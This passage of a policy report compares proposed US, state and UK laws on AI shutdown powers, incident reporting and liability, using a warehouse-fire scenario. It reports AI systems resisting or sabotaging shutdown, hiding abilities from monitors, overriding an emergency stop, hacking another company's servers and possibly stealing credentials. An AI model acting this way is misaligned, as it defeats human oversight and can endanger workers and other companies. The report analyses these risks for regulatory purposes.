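Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. The sponsor's text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A company would have to comply if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions of covered systems and companies every year, so these thresholds could change.

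Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report any "covered incident" they become aware of. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
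- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

An incident of the first kind does not require anyone to be hurt, and the bill does not specify who or what must interfere. The duty to report could therefore apply whether an employee or the software itself disabled the off switch.

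After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security can decide that a covered incident has occurred and then order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days.

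The maximum penalty is $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including by defying an order. Neither penalty requires proof that the company was negligent, reckless or aware of the breach. The "degree of culpability" affects only the amount, and a company that corrects a minor or technical violation within 30 days of discovering it has not broken the law. Using fault to set the amount is sensible in a rule of this kind, because a regulator can act on a missing off switch without proving what anyone knew and can reserve the largest penalties for companies that did know.

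A penalty of $20 million a day would add up to a year's revenue in 25 days for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to defy an order for some time. The bill also lets the attorney general sue for other relief, which matters more against a company of that size.

Read literally, the bill would not cover the warehouse fire. It refers to an instruction to shut down the AI system, but the fire officer ordered the fans off. A lawyer could reply that the bill's definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously by using AI, but it is unclear whether ordinary fans become part of a $100 million system because an agent controls them. One death is also well below the threshold of 10. The loss-of-control category might apply in version 3, but the company would argue that its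 customer wanted the stock protected.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu's office nevertheless presented the bill as an answer to that incident in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The exclusion arguably does not apply to the attack, because the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's servers are no longer in one. But the bill also covers only systems that a company makes available to others, so it would not cover an unreleased model.

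Lieu argues that the bill is needed because AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and no law requires developers to be able to stop it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagrees. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argues that the government is very unlikely to be able to use the power quickly enough to solve such problems, and more likely to misuse it. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal standard and stop trying to do better.

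Thierer is right about speed, since an order that requires a decision by one department and consultation with two other officials would not arrive within the nine minutes in the warehouse case. But a company that has to keep a working off switch can use it without waiting for an order. The worry about a false baseline is fair for regulators but less so for courts, which do not usually accept compliance with a statute as proof of reasonable care.

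According to Perez, in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, without disclosing a specific national security finding. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. Lieu's office cites this episode as a reason to create a proper shutdown power. The episode also bears on the risk of misuse, as evidence that officials may use a broad power without disclosing their grounds. H.R. 9917 at least requires the Secretary to identify an incident, respond in proportion and explain the decision to Congress.

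The off switch may not be enough. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent, including the model, the server that runs the agent's program, the connections to its tools and the power supply. A stop at one can leave the others running. If the company that trained the model cut off the warehouse agent after it had sent the restart command, the fans could keep turning. Cutting off every customer at once could also leave 200 warehouses without working ventilation control, some with toxic fumes to clear. To address this, the bill calls for the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

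### Whose recklessness?

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, addresses hacking and depends on fault. According to Dickinson Wright, it is meant to reach companies that did not know their agents were hacking, and so lacked the intent or knowledge that hacking laws generally require.

According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators (deployers, in this report's terms) that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. This description does not make clear who has to be reckless.

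Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's computers to find out its prices. If the law requires the agent to have been reckless, prosecutors must either prove that software consciously disregarded a risk or persuade the court to judge the agent as if it were a person. If they succeed, the retailer could be guilty because it knew it was running an agent, even if it had taken every precaution. If the law requires the retailer to have been reckless, prosecutors need evidence about its staff, such as proof that a manager read two earlier security alerts and ignored them.

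The second reading is better. In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", where "reckless" describes the user's conduct. American courts also tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The odd wording may come from the existing anti-hacking offence, which covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer and "recklessly causes damage". That wording is clear when one person does both, but confusing when the operator runs the agent and the agent does the damage.

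The word "knowingly" has a similar problem. If it applies only to running an agent, it adds little, because almost every operator knows that it is running one. If the operator must also know that the agent is hacking someone, recklessness about the damage would rarely matter. Legislators could avoid both problems by making it an offence to run an agent while consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will break into other people's computers.

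Even under the second reading, it is hard to say whether an operator who relies on standard monitoring is reckless. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents work so quickly and do so much that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). An operator could argue that it was not reckless to rely on the same monitoring as everyone else. A prosecutor could answer that if nobody can supervise an agent properly, giving it that much access was reckless.

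The standard for developers is lower. MeriTalk reports that they would be criminally and civilly liable if they "knew, or had reason to know" of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Knowledge of what the agent can do is enough, even if the agent is unlikely to do it. Most developers of advanced coding agents could hardly deny having reason to know that their products can find and exploit security flaws. A trial would therefore mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is the usual question in a negligence case.

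A developer could then be convicted for carelessness that would not be a crime for an operator. There is a case for treating them differently, because the developer can change every copy of the agent and knows more about how it works. But prison is a severe penalty for negligence, and Murphy has said he wants the heads of big AI companies to face it. The bill should at least require a gross departure from reasonable care before a developer can be convicted, and leave ordinary carelessness to civil claims.

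Hawley has described the developer's fault in different ways. In his op-ed he wrote of agents designed "in a reckless fashion", and he described criminal charges for companies that know what their agents can do. Krishnan reports that at the Senate hearing Hawley compared AI companies to any manufacturer that has to pay when a faulty product hurts someone, which sounds like strict liability. The standard matters because in version 3 a developer might be strictly liable without being reckless.

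RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that the bill would discourage development during a race with China, and compares it to holding carmakers liable for getaway cars. The comparison is persuasive if a criminal tells an agent to hack a bank. It doesn't work for the attack on Hugging Face, because no one told the agents to carry it out, whereas a person decides to use a getaway car in a robbery.

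### The Illinois shield

As introduced by Senator Bill Cunningham on 4 February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would protect developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer must publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarising its risk assessments. A developer could also qualify through commitments under the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a US federal agency.

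A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime can be one of negligence, so the bill covers fairly ordinary kinds of harm when they occur on a very large scale.

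The shield would remove both negligence and strict liability for the worst accidents but keep them for smaller ones. A careless developer might have to compensate the family if one worker died but owe nothing if 100 did. Even if no company can insure itself against losses of that size, as developers could argue, the cost should be capped or pooled rather than left with the victims. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act in Congress would hold developers strictly liable for defective systems.

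The liability shield would also strengthen the incentive not to test, because recklessness is harder to prove against a developer that never tested. The bill partly guards against this by requiring a protocol that describes how the developer tests for critical harm, but it lets the developer decide how demanding the tests are.

### Emergency orders in California, Congress and Britain

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom presented recommendations that would let California order the immediate shutdown of dangerous models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to have a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the new power would be for cases where a company refuses to contain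 its system. Developers would also have to show they can shut their models down, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

Before issuing an emergency order, California officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. The proposal has one clear advantage over H.R. 9917 because it would let officials act before an incident, while H.R. 9917 lets the Secretary act only after one.

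The proposals would also give regulators unredacted findings from independent testers. If those testers had access to the warehouse agent, the state could have learned about the 12 failed drills before the fire. None of these proposals is law yet, and state legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December.

Congress might prevent California from going ahead. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would as introduced bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that protect people better. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal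 penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in May 2026, backed by 11 MPs. According to TechRound, it would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that created a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life. Data centre operators would have to hold emergency exercises and install equipment that lets them carry out a shutdown order, and they could challenge an order in the High Court. Perez found no law in force that addresses the computing hardware, so such a law would be new. The government had not approved the amendment when TechRound reported on it.

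Any American bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Lieu wants H.R. 9917 passed before that deadline, but it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. The next Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto a bill.

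### Version 4 under each rule

| Measure | Who must act | Duty | Fault required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties postponed) | Developer and deployer | Provide a stop; assign a capable overseer; suspend unsafe use | Probably negligence, for a fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU machinery rules (in force) | Manufacturer | Fit a latching emergency stop; prevent dangerous restarts | None for the breach itself | Varies by country |
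| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developer | Report critical incidents | None for a missed report | $1 million per violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Large AI company | Keep a shutdown ability; report incidents; obey orders | None, though fault affects the amount | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (announced) | Operator | Avoid hacking by agents it runs | Knowingly running the agent, plus recklessness | Criminal and civil liability |
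| AI Agent Accountability Act (announced) | Developer | Take reasonable precautions against hacking | Knew or had reason to know of the capability | Criminal and civil liability, including prison |
| Illinois SB 3444 (introduced) | Frontier developer | Publish and follow a safety protocol | Intention or recklessness, for any liability | Loss of the shield |
| California recommendations (no bill yet) | Large developer | Demonstrate a shutdown ability; obey orders | None reported | None reported |
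| UK amendment (no government approval reported) | Data centre operator | Prepare for and obey shutdown orders | None reported | None reported |

If the warehouse in version 4 were in the EU, the clearest complaint would be under the machinery rules, because the fans restarted during a fire after an emergency stop. There might be a second complaint under the AI Act once its duties apply, if the agent counts as high-risk. The drill results would make the developer's fault much easier to prove and would probably increase the fine, but they would not be needed to show that the stop was defective.

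The pending American bills would do much less. The company that built the warehouse product probably earns too little from it to fall under the AI Kill Switch Act. The company that trained the underlying model might be covered, but it may have kept a working off switch that nobody asked it to use. The AI Agent Accountability Act would not apply, because the agent used controls it had permission to use. It might apply if the agent had stolen a technician's password to get around a locked switch. The Illinois shield would not protect the developer, since one death is not a critical harm. Even after 100 deaths, the developer would lose the shield if a jury found it reckless.

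Most of these bills are responses to hacking and fears of catastrophe, so they fit a warehouse fire badly. H.R. 9917 could cover more of the problem if its first category included instructions to stop equipment that an AI system controls, as well as the system itself, and if responders were among the people entitled to give them. The revenue threshold would also need an exception for agents that control dangerous machinery, because a small company's agent can trap a worker as easily as a large company's.
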